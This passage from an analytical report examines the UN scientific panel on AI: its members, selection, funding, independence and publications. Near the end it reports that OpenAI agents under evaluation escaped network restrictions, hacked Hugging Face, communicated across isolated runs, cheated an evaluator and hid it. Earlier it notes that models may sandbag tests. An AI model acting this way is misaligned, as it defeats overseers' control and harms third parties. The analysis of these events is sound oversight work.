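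The other five are harder to classify by country of work. Ressa has ties to both the Philippines and the United States. The biographies of Coello Coello, Awa Bousso Dramé of Cabo Verde, Bilal Mateen of Pakistan and Maximilian Nickel of Germany do not specify where they work. Even if all five worked outside the Western group, members working in that group would still make up more than half of the Panel.

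Africa's share changes most when members are counted by where they work rather than by nationality. Only three of the eight African members clearly work in Africa. Vukosi Marivate and Joyce Nakatumba Nabende work in their own countries, South Africa and Uganda, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, an Ethiopian, leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso is a professor in Luxembourg, Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal works at Princeton, Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt at ETH Zürich, and Rita Orji of Nigeria at Dalhousie University in Canada.

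The United States gains most when members are counted by where they work instead of by nationality. At least seven work there, but only two of them are American. The other five are Dieng and nationals of Iran, Italy, Latvia, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, counted nine members in the United States, four in the United Kingdom and three in Africa. His article does not list each member's location, but his totals fit the biographies if he placed Ressa and Nickel in the United States and Dramé and Mateen in the United Kingdom. Ressa's placement is debatable, since Rappler is a Philippine news site. Whether the US total is seven or nine makes little difference to the overall picture.

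The limit of two members per nationality therefore still allows one country's institutions to employ many more. Princeton has reached the separate limit of two per affiliation, with Dieng and Aleksandra Korolova of Latvia. ETH Zürich has also reached it if the German Bernhard Schölkopf's professorship there counts as an affiliation alongside his work at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

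People disagree about how much this matters. Kherroubi Garcia sees the movement of African researchers as part of a "brain drain", but argues that members do not lose their backgrounds when they move, and that experience of several countries improves their science. The Envoy article is more pessimistic. It argues that the Panel includes developing countries through individuals who have moved abroad, while those countries' own institutions remain absent. It also says that more than two thirds of members come from the Global North or have dual nationality linking them to it, but it cites no source, and the official list does not record second nationalities.

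Both arguments are reasonable because a seat can both inform the Panel about a country and build expertise there. A Senegalese professor at Princeton can contribute knowledge of Senegal to a discussion of AI in schools, though it may be less current than that of a colleague in Dakar. Her seat does much less to build up a Senegalese university. A member who works at an African university will bring back contacts and a better understanding of the evidence, which students and local officials can use. Counting the Panel's members by nationality overstates how many of them work at African universities.

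### Gender and disciplines

The Panel is close to gender parity, with 19 women and 21 men, though the balance varies by region. Women hold five of the eight seats from Africa and three of the four from Latin America and the Caribbean, but only three of the ten from Asia-Pacific.

The mix of disciplines is much less even. Guterres presented the list in *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* and mentioned expertise in machine learning, data governance, public health, cybersecurity, childhood development and human rights. The Panel does have people in these areas, such as Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, who has spent much of her career on children's rights online. But Kherroubi Garcia found a clear bias towards computer science and engineering. He counted two physicists and one member each from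 philosophy, environmental science, psychology, English, law and medicine, which leaves as many as 32 from technical fields.

These labels are crude. His count has no category for economics, although Leslie Teo was chief economist at GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, before he led the development of a language model for Southeast Asia. Several of the computer scientists also study social questions, including Korolova, who researches AI's effects on society and holds a joint post in public affairs. Even so, few members trained mainly in law or the social sciences, though the Panel's mandate covers AI's effects on work, rights and the distribution of wealth.

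This matters most for the questions that developing countries have asked. *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (Danish, 2026) sets out some of them. Danish, who works at the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank for developing countries, wants the Panel to estimate how much value large AI companies extract from poorer countries' data, and to find out whether AI's economic gains come from replacing workers or making them more productive. These are problems for economists. A computer scientist can explain what a model does with the data, but that doesn't establish what the data was worth or who should have been paid for it. The Panel can consult outside economists informally, but they would have no part in deciding the report's conclusions.

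Some critics think the Panel's membership has already affected its priorities. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argue that the first report emphasised frontier AI and catastrophic risk over the harms of existing systems, and that this matched the research interests of some of the best-known members. They object that the Panel did not explain how it ranked its topics, so readers cannot tell whether the ranking reflects the evidence or the people who wrote it. They do not claim that these members acted improperly. The match alone does not show that members' interests shaped the ranking, because people often study risks they think are serious, and they may be right. If the Panel published its method for choosing topics, readers could at least check whether it had applied the same test to each.

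### What balance by nationality can show

A wide range of nationalities makes it more likely that someone on the Panel has seen a given problem firsthand. Marivate co-founded Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages, and Teo's team built its model for languages that the largest developers have often served poorly. They are more likely than a panel drawn entirely from California to notice when a claim about what AI can do holds only in English. But this is an argument for choosing people with such experience, and nationality is only a rough guide to who has it.

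Nationality also affects whether governments find a panel acceptable. Oweke argues in his Council on Foreign Relations article that governments give political legitimacy to institutions they see as representing diverse national circumstances. The appointment debate offers some support for this. Mexico said it was proud of Coello Coello's selection, and the Group of 77 and China welcomed the effort to achieve broad geographical representation. A report by 40 Europeans and Americans would have been much easier for these countries to dismiss. However, a member's nationality can also reduce support for the Panel, as Ukraine's objection to Neznamov shows, and 156 member states have no national on the Panel.

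Panel members speak for themselves, and no government can instruct or replace them, so a count of their nationalities cannot show that the Panel represents anyone. Hoda Heidari, for example, is an Iranian citizen who teaches at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. She brings expertise on machine learning and society, but she does not speak for the Iranian government. The same is true of the two American and two Chinese members and their governments, so agreement among the 40 members does not mean that their 37 countries agree.

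Governments do not always keep to this distinction. Mexico expects Coello Coello to help bring the Global South's scientific perspectives into international standards. The United States complained that states had too little time to find candidates "who would represent their core interests". Yet the resolution, which it had allowed to pass by consensus, requires members to serve in a personal capacity. Governments that treat members as their delegates may also hold them responsible for unwelcome findings. This could be uncomfortable for a member who works at a state university or a state-owned bank.

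### The dispute over how open the selection was

The United States complained that the UN chose the members "behind closed doors, with a short timeframe, and without adequate consultation". According to the transcript in the United Nations' *General Assembly*, the US representative said that the UN had consulted too little with member states and UN agencies, and had not given governments enough time to nominate candidates.

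The UN has replied mainly by describing its procedure. In his statement after the vote, Guterres stressed the number of candidates and the "independent review" by three UN bodies, and did not mention the complaint. The UN also says that the call was public and open to candidates from every country, and that it chose members on merit before weighing region, gender and the other criteria.

The call and its criteria were public, and two of the three reviewing bodies were UN agencies, so the claim that agencies lacked an adequate say is weak. The complaint about time is more a matter of opinion. Five weeks is short for a government that wants to consult its universities and companies before backing a candidate, but it was long enough to attract applications from over 140 countries. The Assembly had also published the selection rules in August, a month before the call opened.

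The UN has explained much less about how it narrowed 2,600 applications to 40 names. Its public account does not include a shortlist, the reviewers' names or scores, or the weight they gave to government nominations. Unsuccessful candidates therefore cannot tell whether the reviewers thought their work too weak or already had enough people from their region. Calling the review "independent" is also generous, because all three reviewing bodies belong to the UN system and provide staff for the Panel's secretariat.

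Other governments were more satisfied. The European Union commended the UN for a balanced and scientifically credible list, and Spain called the selection rigorous. The Group of 77 repeated its view that the process should be "transparent, inclusive, and merit-based", but praised only the geographical spread. But Iran wanted the selection to be "intergovernmental in its nature", which would have given states more control. The United States, which agrees with Iran on little else about AI at the UN, also wanted governments to have a larger role.

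Involving governments more closely would not necessarily have made the process more transparent. The *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, from the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, combined open nominations with a list that the Secretary-General would draw up and a council of 40 member states would approve. Fewer governments would have approved the list, and someone in the UN would still have had to choose the names. The independent committee that CADE found in the May 2025 draft would have made this choice instead of the Secretary-General, but it could also have deliberated in private.

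Nothing in the Panel's membership suggests that the UN used the selection's lack of openness against the United States. The country has the maximum number of nationals on the Panel, and its universities and companies employ more of the members than those of any other country. Outsiders cannot judge whether the UN picked the strongest candidates, because they don't know who else applied. At the next selection, the UN could answer much of the criticism by publishing the number of candidates left at each stage, the names of the reviewers and a short reason for each appointment, without identifying anyone it turned down.

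## The Panel's independence, money and staff

Nobody outside the Panel can change its findings, but some members work for companies whose AI it may have to assess, and UN officials run its secretariat. Outsiders cannot check how the Panel handles conflicts of interest, because neither the members' declarations nor any rules of procedure appear to be public.

### Promises and reporting lines

The founding resolution requires members to disclose their interests. Members also have the legal status of UN "experts on mission", which applies to people who work for the UN without joining its staff. According to the Panel, each member promised on taking up this status not to seek or accept instructions about the work from any government or other source.

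The status also gives members immunity from lawsuits over what they say and write for the UN. In 1999 the International Court of Justice advised that Malaysia had to respect this immunity for Param Cumaraswamy, a UN human rights expert whom companies had sued over remarks in an interview. A developer that dislikes a finding would therefore struggle to sue a Panel member over it.

The promise is less useful against pressures that involve no instructions. For example, a researcher might soften a sentence about her employer's model because she hopes for a promotion, even though nobody told her to.

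Three staff members of the United Nations University, the UN's research and teaching institution, helped draft and edit the first report. As another safeguard, they answer to the Panel on content and wording, and to the university only on administrative matters. However, they must share what they produce with the rest of the secretariat, so UN officials can see drafts. The United Nations says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the findings need no UN review or approval. Officials may still comment on a draft, and no published rule covers how the Panel should handle their comments.

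### Members' ties to companies and governments

During the negotiations, governments widely agreed that the Panel needed protection from large technology companies, according to Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations. He doubts this is achievable, because four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology firms. He adds that some of these firms have faced accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their staff.

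Oweke does not name the four, but judging by the United Nations biographies, they appear to be Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. No member lists a post at OpenAI or Anthropic, but Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI and Google in Anthropic, so the Panel still has indirect ties to both companies.

Panel members Tuka Alhanai, Awa Bousso Dramé, Vukosi Marivate, Román Orús and Piotr Sankowski have each founded or run a smaller company that works with AI or data. These companies' interests differ from Microsoft's, and a start-up might gain from a finding that a few large companies have too much power.

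Some members have ties to governments instead. Yutaka Matsuo chairs the expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Andrei Neznamov chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Non-profit work can also create an interest. Bengio helps to lead an AI safety non-profit, which would have a stronger case for funding if the Panel found the risks of AI to be serious.

The resolution handles conflicts of interest through disclosure and does not exclude anyone for working in industry. The European Union (2025) set a stricter standard for the scientific panel that supports its AI Act: experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The four company researchers on the UN Panel would probably have been ineligible under that rule. The UN's approach lets the Panel draw on people who know how large developers work, which is valuable because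 the Panel has no access to unpublished company data. But the approach only works if someone acts on the disclosures, for example by keeping a Meta employee from drafting a passage about Meta, and there is no public sign of a rule requiring this.

### Donors and costs

The resolution requires support for the Panel to come from the UN's existing resources and voluntary contributions. The first report thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic group. It says the Panel could not have done its job without them.

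The UN does not appear to have published the Panel's budget or the size of any donation. The resolution requires donations to be public, and naming the donors may satisfy this, but readers cannot tell what share of the work the Omidyar money paid for.

The Panel's total cost is probably small by UN standards. Its members are unpaid, and by July they had met once in person, for three days in Madrid in April, and more than 60 times online. Spain's contribution may have included hosting the Madrid meeting. The largest cost is likely to be staff time. The Panel's first report lists 21 people in the secretariat, but not how much of their working week they spent on the Panel's work.

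A small budget makes each donor more important. If four donors cover most of the cash costs, one of them could cause real difficulty by withdrawing, even if it never asked the Panel to change the wording of a report. The Panel would be safer with more donors, or with a few that had committed their money for the full three years.

Four Panel members are nationals of the three donor countries, and Matsuo advises one of the donor governments. This overlap is unsurprising, because countries that care about AI governance tend to have both experts and money to offer. It would become a problem if a government funded a brief on a subject where it wanted a particular answer, and outsiders cannot rule that out while the conditions of the gifts are unknown.

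### A secretariat that states had wanted elsewhere

Governments also tried to protect the Panel from the UN itself. Oweke writes that UN agencies with overlapping responsibilities for AI compete for shrinking donor funds and lobby governments for wording that favours them. Governments therefore wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help, he writes. They did not want to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and preferred to draw on a working group of all the UN agencies that deal with AI.

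The digital office, headed by Amandeep Singh Gill, now coordinates the secretariat, although states wanted different leadership. Nine of the 21 people named in the first report, including Gill, come from this office. Another nine are rapporteurs from five other UN bodies, including UNESCO, the ITU and the UN human rights office, which gives states the range of agencies they wanted. The remaining three are the drafting staff.

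The UN also describes the secretariat's role more broadly than Oweke says governments intended. It includes logistical and administrative help and "other substantive support as requested by the Panel". This wording lets the members decide whether to ask for substantive support. But the members are 40 unpaid people with other jobs, and by Ressa's account they wrote their first report in about a month and a half, so they will be tempted to ask for a lot of help.

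The arrangement is most awkward when the Panel assesses the UN's own work. UNESCO supplied three of the rapporteurs and is responsible for the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. If the Panel wrote a thematic brief on whether existing governance instruments work, it would have to judge that recommendation with UNESCO staff in its secretariat. The special reporting line covers only the three drafters, not the rapporteurs. The Panel has already called a UN-based platform for dialogue with developers a promising option. Its members could easily have reached that view on their own, but readers would trust it more if the secretariat did not belong to the organisation that stands to benefit.

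### The criticism from Umeå

A week after the first report came out, Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden argued in Tech Policy Press that it did not establish the Panel's independence. They do not oppose the project, and one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the advisory body that had proposed a scientific panel.

Part of their criticism was that it was unclear whether governments could filter the Panel's work or whether the Panel set its own agenda, and that it reports on a political calendar it does not control. The UN has a good answer to most of this. No government approves the reports, the members choose the subjects of their briefs, and the Panel says it had full discretion over the contents of the first report. The calendar remains a constraint, since the annual report has to be ready for the Dialogue.

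The UN's answer on money and interests is much weaker. Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the report named donors without giving amounts, conditions or the split between money and in-kind help, and contained no declarations from individual members. They called this "not evidence of capture" but a reason for itemised disclosure, which is normal on other international scientific committees. They also found it ironic that a body that warns about concentrated power relies on three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth. The UN replies in general terms that members must disclose their interests and serve in a personal capacity, but disclosure to the UN does not tell readers which members own shares in which companies.

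Their article is a small example of how public disclosure works. It ends with a note on Dignum's former role and another in which Tech Policy Press says it has received Omidyar funding. The notes help readers weigh the argument without discrediting it.

Tucker and colleagues also questioned the Panel's evidence. The Panel warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but it based many of its claims about AI's capabilities on results from developers or organisations close to them. This is partly because the Panel's mandate only allows it to review existing research, and companies produce much of that research. Ressa told reporters on 1 July that independent access for measurement was one of the main things missing. Until that access exists, the Panel could at least label results that come from a developer's own tests.

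They also objected that the Panel dwelt on the weaknesses of governance frameworks instead of building on rules already in force, such as the EU's AI Act, and that it smoothed over disagreement among its members. Ressa had defended the search for consensus at the launch, describing the findings as "the minimum we all agree on", according to the United Nations transcript. She said the most contested claims needed the most evidence and the most negotiation. Seeking consensus protects readers from exaggeration, but it also hides how far some members wanted to go, and on which subjects.

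Seeking consensus also makes conflicts of interest more important. One member with a stake in the outcome would rarely change the result of a majority vote, but one persistent objector can weaken a sentence when 40 people are looking for wording they can all accept. The Panel has partly guarded against this by allowing members to disagree with individual points, but it has not explained how many objections are enough to remove a finding.

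Rules of procedure would normally settle such questions. The resolution left the members to write their own, and around the launch in July the menu of the Panel's website had entries for the report, the members, a timeline, common questions and resources, but none for rules or declarations of interest. Tucker and colleagues proposed five remedies. The Panel could adopt three by itself:

- publish its method for choosing topics and settling disagreements
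- publish records of its deliberations and its responses to outside experts
- set out competing scientific views where members do not agree

The other two would need the UN and its member states to act. One is to publish interests and funding in full, backed by a standing committee that could exclude members from work where they have a conflict of interest. The other is to pool donations, so that no gift pays for a specific report, and to separate the scientific work from the digital office. Publishing declarations of interest would be the easiest first step, because the members have already had to make them.

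### The Byline Times investigation

In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, published by the British outlet Byline Times on 25 September 2026, Ahmed (2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the investigation. The published safeguard is still the duty to disclose.

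A person has a conflict of interest when they have a reason to favour one side, whether or not they act on it, so acknowledging a conflict is not the same as admitting bias.

The Omidyar Network announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic, according to a Guardian disclosure quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation. The disclosure does not give the size of the holding. An Omidyar fund helped to pay for the Panel's first report, which includes a box on Anthropic's Mythos model. The report's acknowledgements page does not mention that a donor to the Panel has invested in a company the Panel assesses.

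Other claims of bias, such as Tucker and colleagues' point about the emphasis on frontier AI, are inferences from what the Panel wrote. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the report leaves out the people responsible for AI's harms. Such patterns could come from a donor's influence, but just as easily from the members' honest judgement or a rushed deadline. Showing that a tie influenced a finding would require something like an earlier draft with a stronger sentence and a record of who asked to change it. No such evidence has become public, and any that exists probably would not, because the Panel does not publish its deliberations.

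The Panel is evidently willing to criticise one of the most powerful American developers, which is some evidence in its favour. Four days before the Byline Times article, its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief on a security breach by AI agents that OpenAI was testing, and faulted the neglect of basic cybersecurity. This is a poor test of the Panel's independence from the Omidyar Network, however, because OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival. A brief critical of Anthropic would be a better test.

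### The UN's cash shortage

Donors matter more when the UN has little money of its own. Its regular budget for 2026 was $3.45 billion, about 7% less than the year before, and it abolished about 2,900 posts on 1 January, according to Jose Navarro's commentary *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026). Some member states also pay late or not at all. On 1 July, the day the Panel launched its first report, the UN's controller said the regular budget had no cash beyond August. He expected the United States to owe about $1.8 billion by the end of the year if it paid nothing more, as Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) reported.

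The day before, the General Assembly had brought some relief by suspending, for a four-year trial, an old rule that made the UN credit unspent money back to member states even when it was unspent only because states had not paid it. Without the change, the UN would have had to return $420 million from the regular budget in January 2027. The controller called the new rule a big improvement but not a fix, and Guterres has since proposed a 2027 budget that is another $40.8 million lower, with further job cuts, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026).

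It is unclear whether the Panel has lost any staff because of the shortage. It still published its September brief. But because it relies on "existing resources", it competes with the rest of the UN for staff, and each cut makes it more dependent on gifts. This arrangement also gives the United States, which voted against the Panel's membership, indirect leverage over the Panel. The US gives the Panel nothing directly, but its unpaid dues shrink the budget that pays the Panel's support staff.

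### A change of Secretary-General

Guterres, who has promoted the Panel since before it existed, leaves office on 31 December 2026. By early December the Security Council had not agreed on a successor to recommend to the Assembly. In its tenth straw poll, 11 of its 15 members supported Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, but two of the five that can veto a candidate objected to her (ABC News, *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general*, 2026). Some diplomats expect one of the UN's under-secretaries-general to act as caretaker if the deadlock continues. The UN Charter has no provision for this situation (Massoud, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?*, 2026).

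The members themselves are fairly safe, because their terms run until February 2029 and the resolution gives the Secretary-General no power to dismiss them.

Their support is less secure, because a new Secretary-General normally chooses a new senior team and could replace Gill, who coordinates the secretariat, or move its work to another part of the UN. Moving it might please the states that never wanted the digital office in charge, but a change of staff in January or February would come at a bad time, since the Panel has to present its first full annual report in early May 2027. A caretaker Secretary-General would probably leave the arrangement alone, but would have less authority to defend the Panel's posts or raise money for it.

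Candidates for Secretary-General must also avoid a United States veto, which gives them a reason not to champion a body that Washington dislikes. This may matter more than their own views on the Panel. It applies even to Grynspan, who knows the problem well because she leads UNCTAD, which has warned about the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries. The next Secretary-General will also draw up the list of candidates for the next Panel.

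## What the Panel has published and how it was received

By the end of September 2026 the Panel had published two assessments. The preliminary report of 1 July surveys the whole field, and the thematic brief of 21 September examines a single security breach that became public after the report came out. So far, most documented uses of either have been by journalists, academics and the UN itself.

### How the members reached "broad consensus"

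The Panel produced the preliminary report in about three months, mostly through online meetings. The 58-page report presents findings in seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights and child safety. Its reference list has 386 entries, several of them duplicates, which suggests that the working groups wrote separately and merged their texts late.

In the disclaimer, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes this consensus as "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous". The report therefore reflects roughly what the forty members think, but readers can't attribute any particular sentence to all of them. Ressa made a stronger claim at the launch, when she called the findings the minimum on which everyone agreed.

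The Panel also doesn't indicate how strong the agreement is on each finding. Readers can't tell whether thirty-nine members support a statement or only twenty-five. This is a serious gap, because the Panel describes its job as documenting scientists' disagreements as well as their consensus. It does this well for outside research, for example by setting out economic forecasts that differ by a factor of ten, but it doesn't identify any point on which its own members disagree.

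The speed also led to mistakes. In the chapter on the economy, the Panel wrote that roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The executive summary gives the figure as "over 60%", replaces 1940 with 1945, and doesn't mention the United States. Little in the report depends on the figure, but busy officials are most likely to read the summary. During the summer, the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page offered the summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French, so an official who reads only Arabic or Spanish could not have checked the summary against the full text.

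### What the report found

The Panel's main warning is that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI can do. Part of the problem is that developers hold most of the information about safety. According to the Panel, companies largely design the tests of their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Without the kind of standardised independent assessment that medicines and aircraft go through, the Panel wrote, assurance of AI safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

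Even an independent tester with full access would struggle. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training. It may also recognise a test and behave differently. If it deliberately did badly on a test of dangerous skills, for instance, the tester would underestimate those skills.

The Panel also found more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to codes of ethics and technical standards. They are fragmented and mostly operate at the level of individual companies, and their real-world effects are rarely measured. Some have no means of measurement, while others have measures only for inputs, such as money spent or training courses held.

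This finding shows only that evidence is missing, so a government could not use it to justify scrapping a law or to prove that a law works. The Panel was less careful elsewhere in the report, where it wrote that "most instruments needed already exist" and that the open question is how to apply them. It is hard to see how the members could know this with so little evidence about what the existing instruments achieve.

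These gaps create what the Panel calls an evidence dilemma. A government that waits for proof that AI agents can evade their developers' controls may get that proof from a serious accident. If it acts earlier, it may impose costly rules against a danger that turns out to be small. The Panel regards the dilemma as "serious but not insurmountable". It suggests harder tests in realistic settings, better methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring of AI systems after release.

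Specialists would have found little of this new, as one would expect from a body that may only review existing research. For the evidence dilemma and developers' control of safety information, the Panel cites the International AI Safety Report, an earlier assessment whose first author is also Bengio. What is new is that experts from 37 countries, including Russia and China, put their names to the Panel's findings. This may matter to a government that would distrust the same findings from a group of Western scientists.

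The report is more original, and probably more useful to most ministries, where it describes the conditions under which AI helps. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and it prevented blindness because a care network already existed to treat the people it identified. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, a standard chatbot raised mathematics practice scores by 48%, and an AI tutor that gave guided hints raised them by 127%. When the researchers later tested the students, those who had relied on the standard chatbot did worse. An education minister could use that result when deciding which product to buy.

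The evidence on jobs is more mixed. One study found a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. A Danish study found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel takes the contrast as evidence that national institutions shape the outcome, although the results may also differ because the studies covered different workers and used different methods. The Panel sensibly lists the effect on labour markets among the questions science cannot yet answer with confidence.

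The capability figures run only to May 2026, and AI has since advanced so quickly that the benchmark scores are out of date. This does not weaken the warning about safeguards, which depends on the gap between capabilities and controls rather than on any particular score.

### Where the Panel came close to giving advice

One passage calls dialogue with frontier developers "critical" and a UN-based platform "promising", which makes it useful for judging how well the members followed the rule to be non-prescriptive.

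The Panel lists places where developers, governments and scientists already talk, including the AI summits, several large conferences, standards bodies, the network of national AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. It describes each as "thematic, partial and ad hoc". A researcher could check this assessment, but "critical" and "promising" are judgements about what governments ought to want.

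The passage also has no references, although the report has hundreds. The Panel's task is to synthesise research, yet it cites no study showing that dialogue changes what developers do. The members worded the passage mildly, describing the UN platform as only one option and a complement to the others, but they still went beyond reporting evidence.

The Panel took firmer positions on policy in other passages. It wrote that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to develop safer systems. It also argued against banning all minors from generative AI, because a ban would conflict with useful applications in education and health care.

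The Co-Chairs were stricter about avoiding policy recommendations when answering questions in person. At the launch, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to analyse models before release. According to the United Nations transcript, Bengio replied that recommendations would make the Panel's work "very politicized" and harm its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said the report was usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it did not prescribe policy.

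The Panel was therefore willing to call a UN discussion platform promising but would not comment on an international inspector. The reason may be political, since few governments would object to another forum, while a body that tested models before release could delay products from American and Chinese companies. If the members apply the rule most strictly to the proposals that would constrain developers most, it will limit their influence on the questions where governments most need an outside opinion.

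Others soon added the advice that the Panel had left out. António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). In the press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), Ressa called the risks to societies, security and "our species" too high. Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the secretariat, called the realities in the report "independently verified". That overstates what the Panel did, because its members did not repeat any of the tests they cited.

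Journalists also made the findings sound more definite. The Panel had written that the window for shared evidence standards and global oversight "remains open". The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) reported in its headline that the Panel had warned the window to govern AI was closing. The Panel had also cited one study in which the length of "certain software tasks" that AI could complete doubled every four to seven months. Le Poidevin reported this in a news story as a doubling in the complexity of AI's tasks in general. Neither reading is absurd, but a minister who relied on the coverage would think the evidence was stronger than the Panel had found it.

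### The breach at Hugging Face

The September brief is about AI agents, programs that can use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and evaluating for cybersecurity skills got around restrictions on their network access. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models. They also communicated across test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, no human directed the individual steps.

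The Panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio said researchers had long expected loss of control to result from three conditions: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. In his view, the incident was the first time all three had occurred together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

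In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Panel drew the immediate lesson that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its "more insidious and grave concern" was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

The two lessons call for different responses. If poor security was the whole problem, better barriers would solve it. If training also produces agents that look for ways around barriers, better barriers may work for now but fail against a more capable agent that understands them. The incident is good evidence of poor security, because the barriers failed. It is weaker evidence of a problem with training, since one breach cannot show how often training produces such behaviour. However, the Panel also drew on wider research and did not treat the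 case as isolated.

The Panel declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, but it did not treat this uncertainty as reassuring. It argued that OpenAI's agents could be stopped, but that this does not show people will be able to stop more capable ones.

The brief's most useful point for governments is that AI failures can cross company and national borders, and no single organisation or country observes enough of them to recognise every emerging problem. The Panel also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security". At the UN this phrase usually refers to the work of the Security Council, so using it brings the Panel close to the limits of its non-military mandate.

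The members followed the non-prescriptive rule more carefully in the brief than in the July report. They reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, and offered them as options. But Panel member Qinghua Lu said in the press release that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". The UN's news service then ran the story under the headline *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), and Global Issues republished it.

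### Two months from disclosure to assessment

The brief was also the first test of how quickly the Panel can respond to an event. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the main dates before the brief:

- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the breach.
- 20 July: OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.
- 21 July: OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility.
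- 26 August: OpenAI published its technical report.
- 21 September: the Panel published its brief.

The Panel published its brief 62 days after OpenAI's admission and 26 days after the company's technical report. This is fast for forty people who have other jobs and must agree on a text. Without the power to issue briefs, the Panel would have had to wait for its next annual report, in May 2027.

The Panel also had to change its plans. At the launch in July, Ressa spoke of a brief on children, but at the end of September the Panel's website listed only the one on the breach. The choice shows that the members can respond to events, though subjects that matter more to many governments received less attention as a result.

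Others reacted sooner. The entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), is dated 21 July, but it is a short AI-generated summary, useful for counting incidents but not for interpreting them.

The timing of the brief depended heavily on disclosures by the two companies and on an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. If OpenAI had published its technical report in November, the Panel would have had to wait or write with much less evidence. When its members were finishing the July report, which describes AI systems breaking safety instructions in laboratories, they had no way of knowing that the agents were already active in real systems.

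The Panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version" to have it ready for world leaders in New York that week. It has promised to post updates and keep the earlier versions available, so outsiders will be able to see what the members changed, though the members have been less open about their deliberations.

### Who is responsible when an agent breaks the rules

The main criticism of both publications is that they describe AI as acting on its own and so draw attention away from the companies that build it.

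Salvaggio made this case against the July report by comparing its definition of AI with earlier ones. The OECD's 2019 definition mentioned "human-defined objectives" and systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy. Later definitions dropped one or both phrases.

| Definition | Human-defined objectives | Systems designed to operate with some autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Yes | Yes |
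| OECD, 2023 | No | No |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | No | Yes |
| The Panel, 2026 | No | No |

The Panel's version goes further by leaving out objectives altogether and describing AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio argues such language makes AI sound like a being with experiences. He also thinks warnings about AI's extraordinary power are free advertising for the industry. Since governments use UN texts as a reference, he expects the omission of objectives to spread into their policies.

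Salvaggio is right about the wording, but the consequences are less clear. A legal definition only has to identify what a law covers, and other articles can state who is responsible. The EU AI Act's definition does not mention human-defined objectives, yet the Act places duties on the companies that provide AI systems. The Panel also discusses companies' choices at length elsewhere in the report. It wrote that AI's power to persuade is "engineered, not inevitable", and Salvaggio quotes a passage that traces harm to design and deployment decisions. A government that copied only the definition would miss that discussion, so the Panel would lose nothing by adding a few words about developers in 2027.

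Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) attacked the September brief more sharply in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the agents' harmful shortcuts were the logical result of OpenAI giving them a fixed goal, removing the legitimate ways to reach it and enforcing its rules weakly, not a malfunction. In their view, this was an ordinary failure of security and oversight, which the Panel turned into a technical mystery by choosing the case and presenting it as an example of loss of control.

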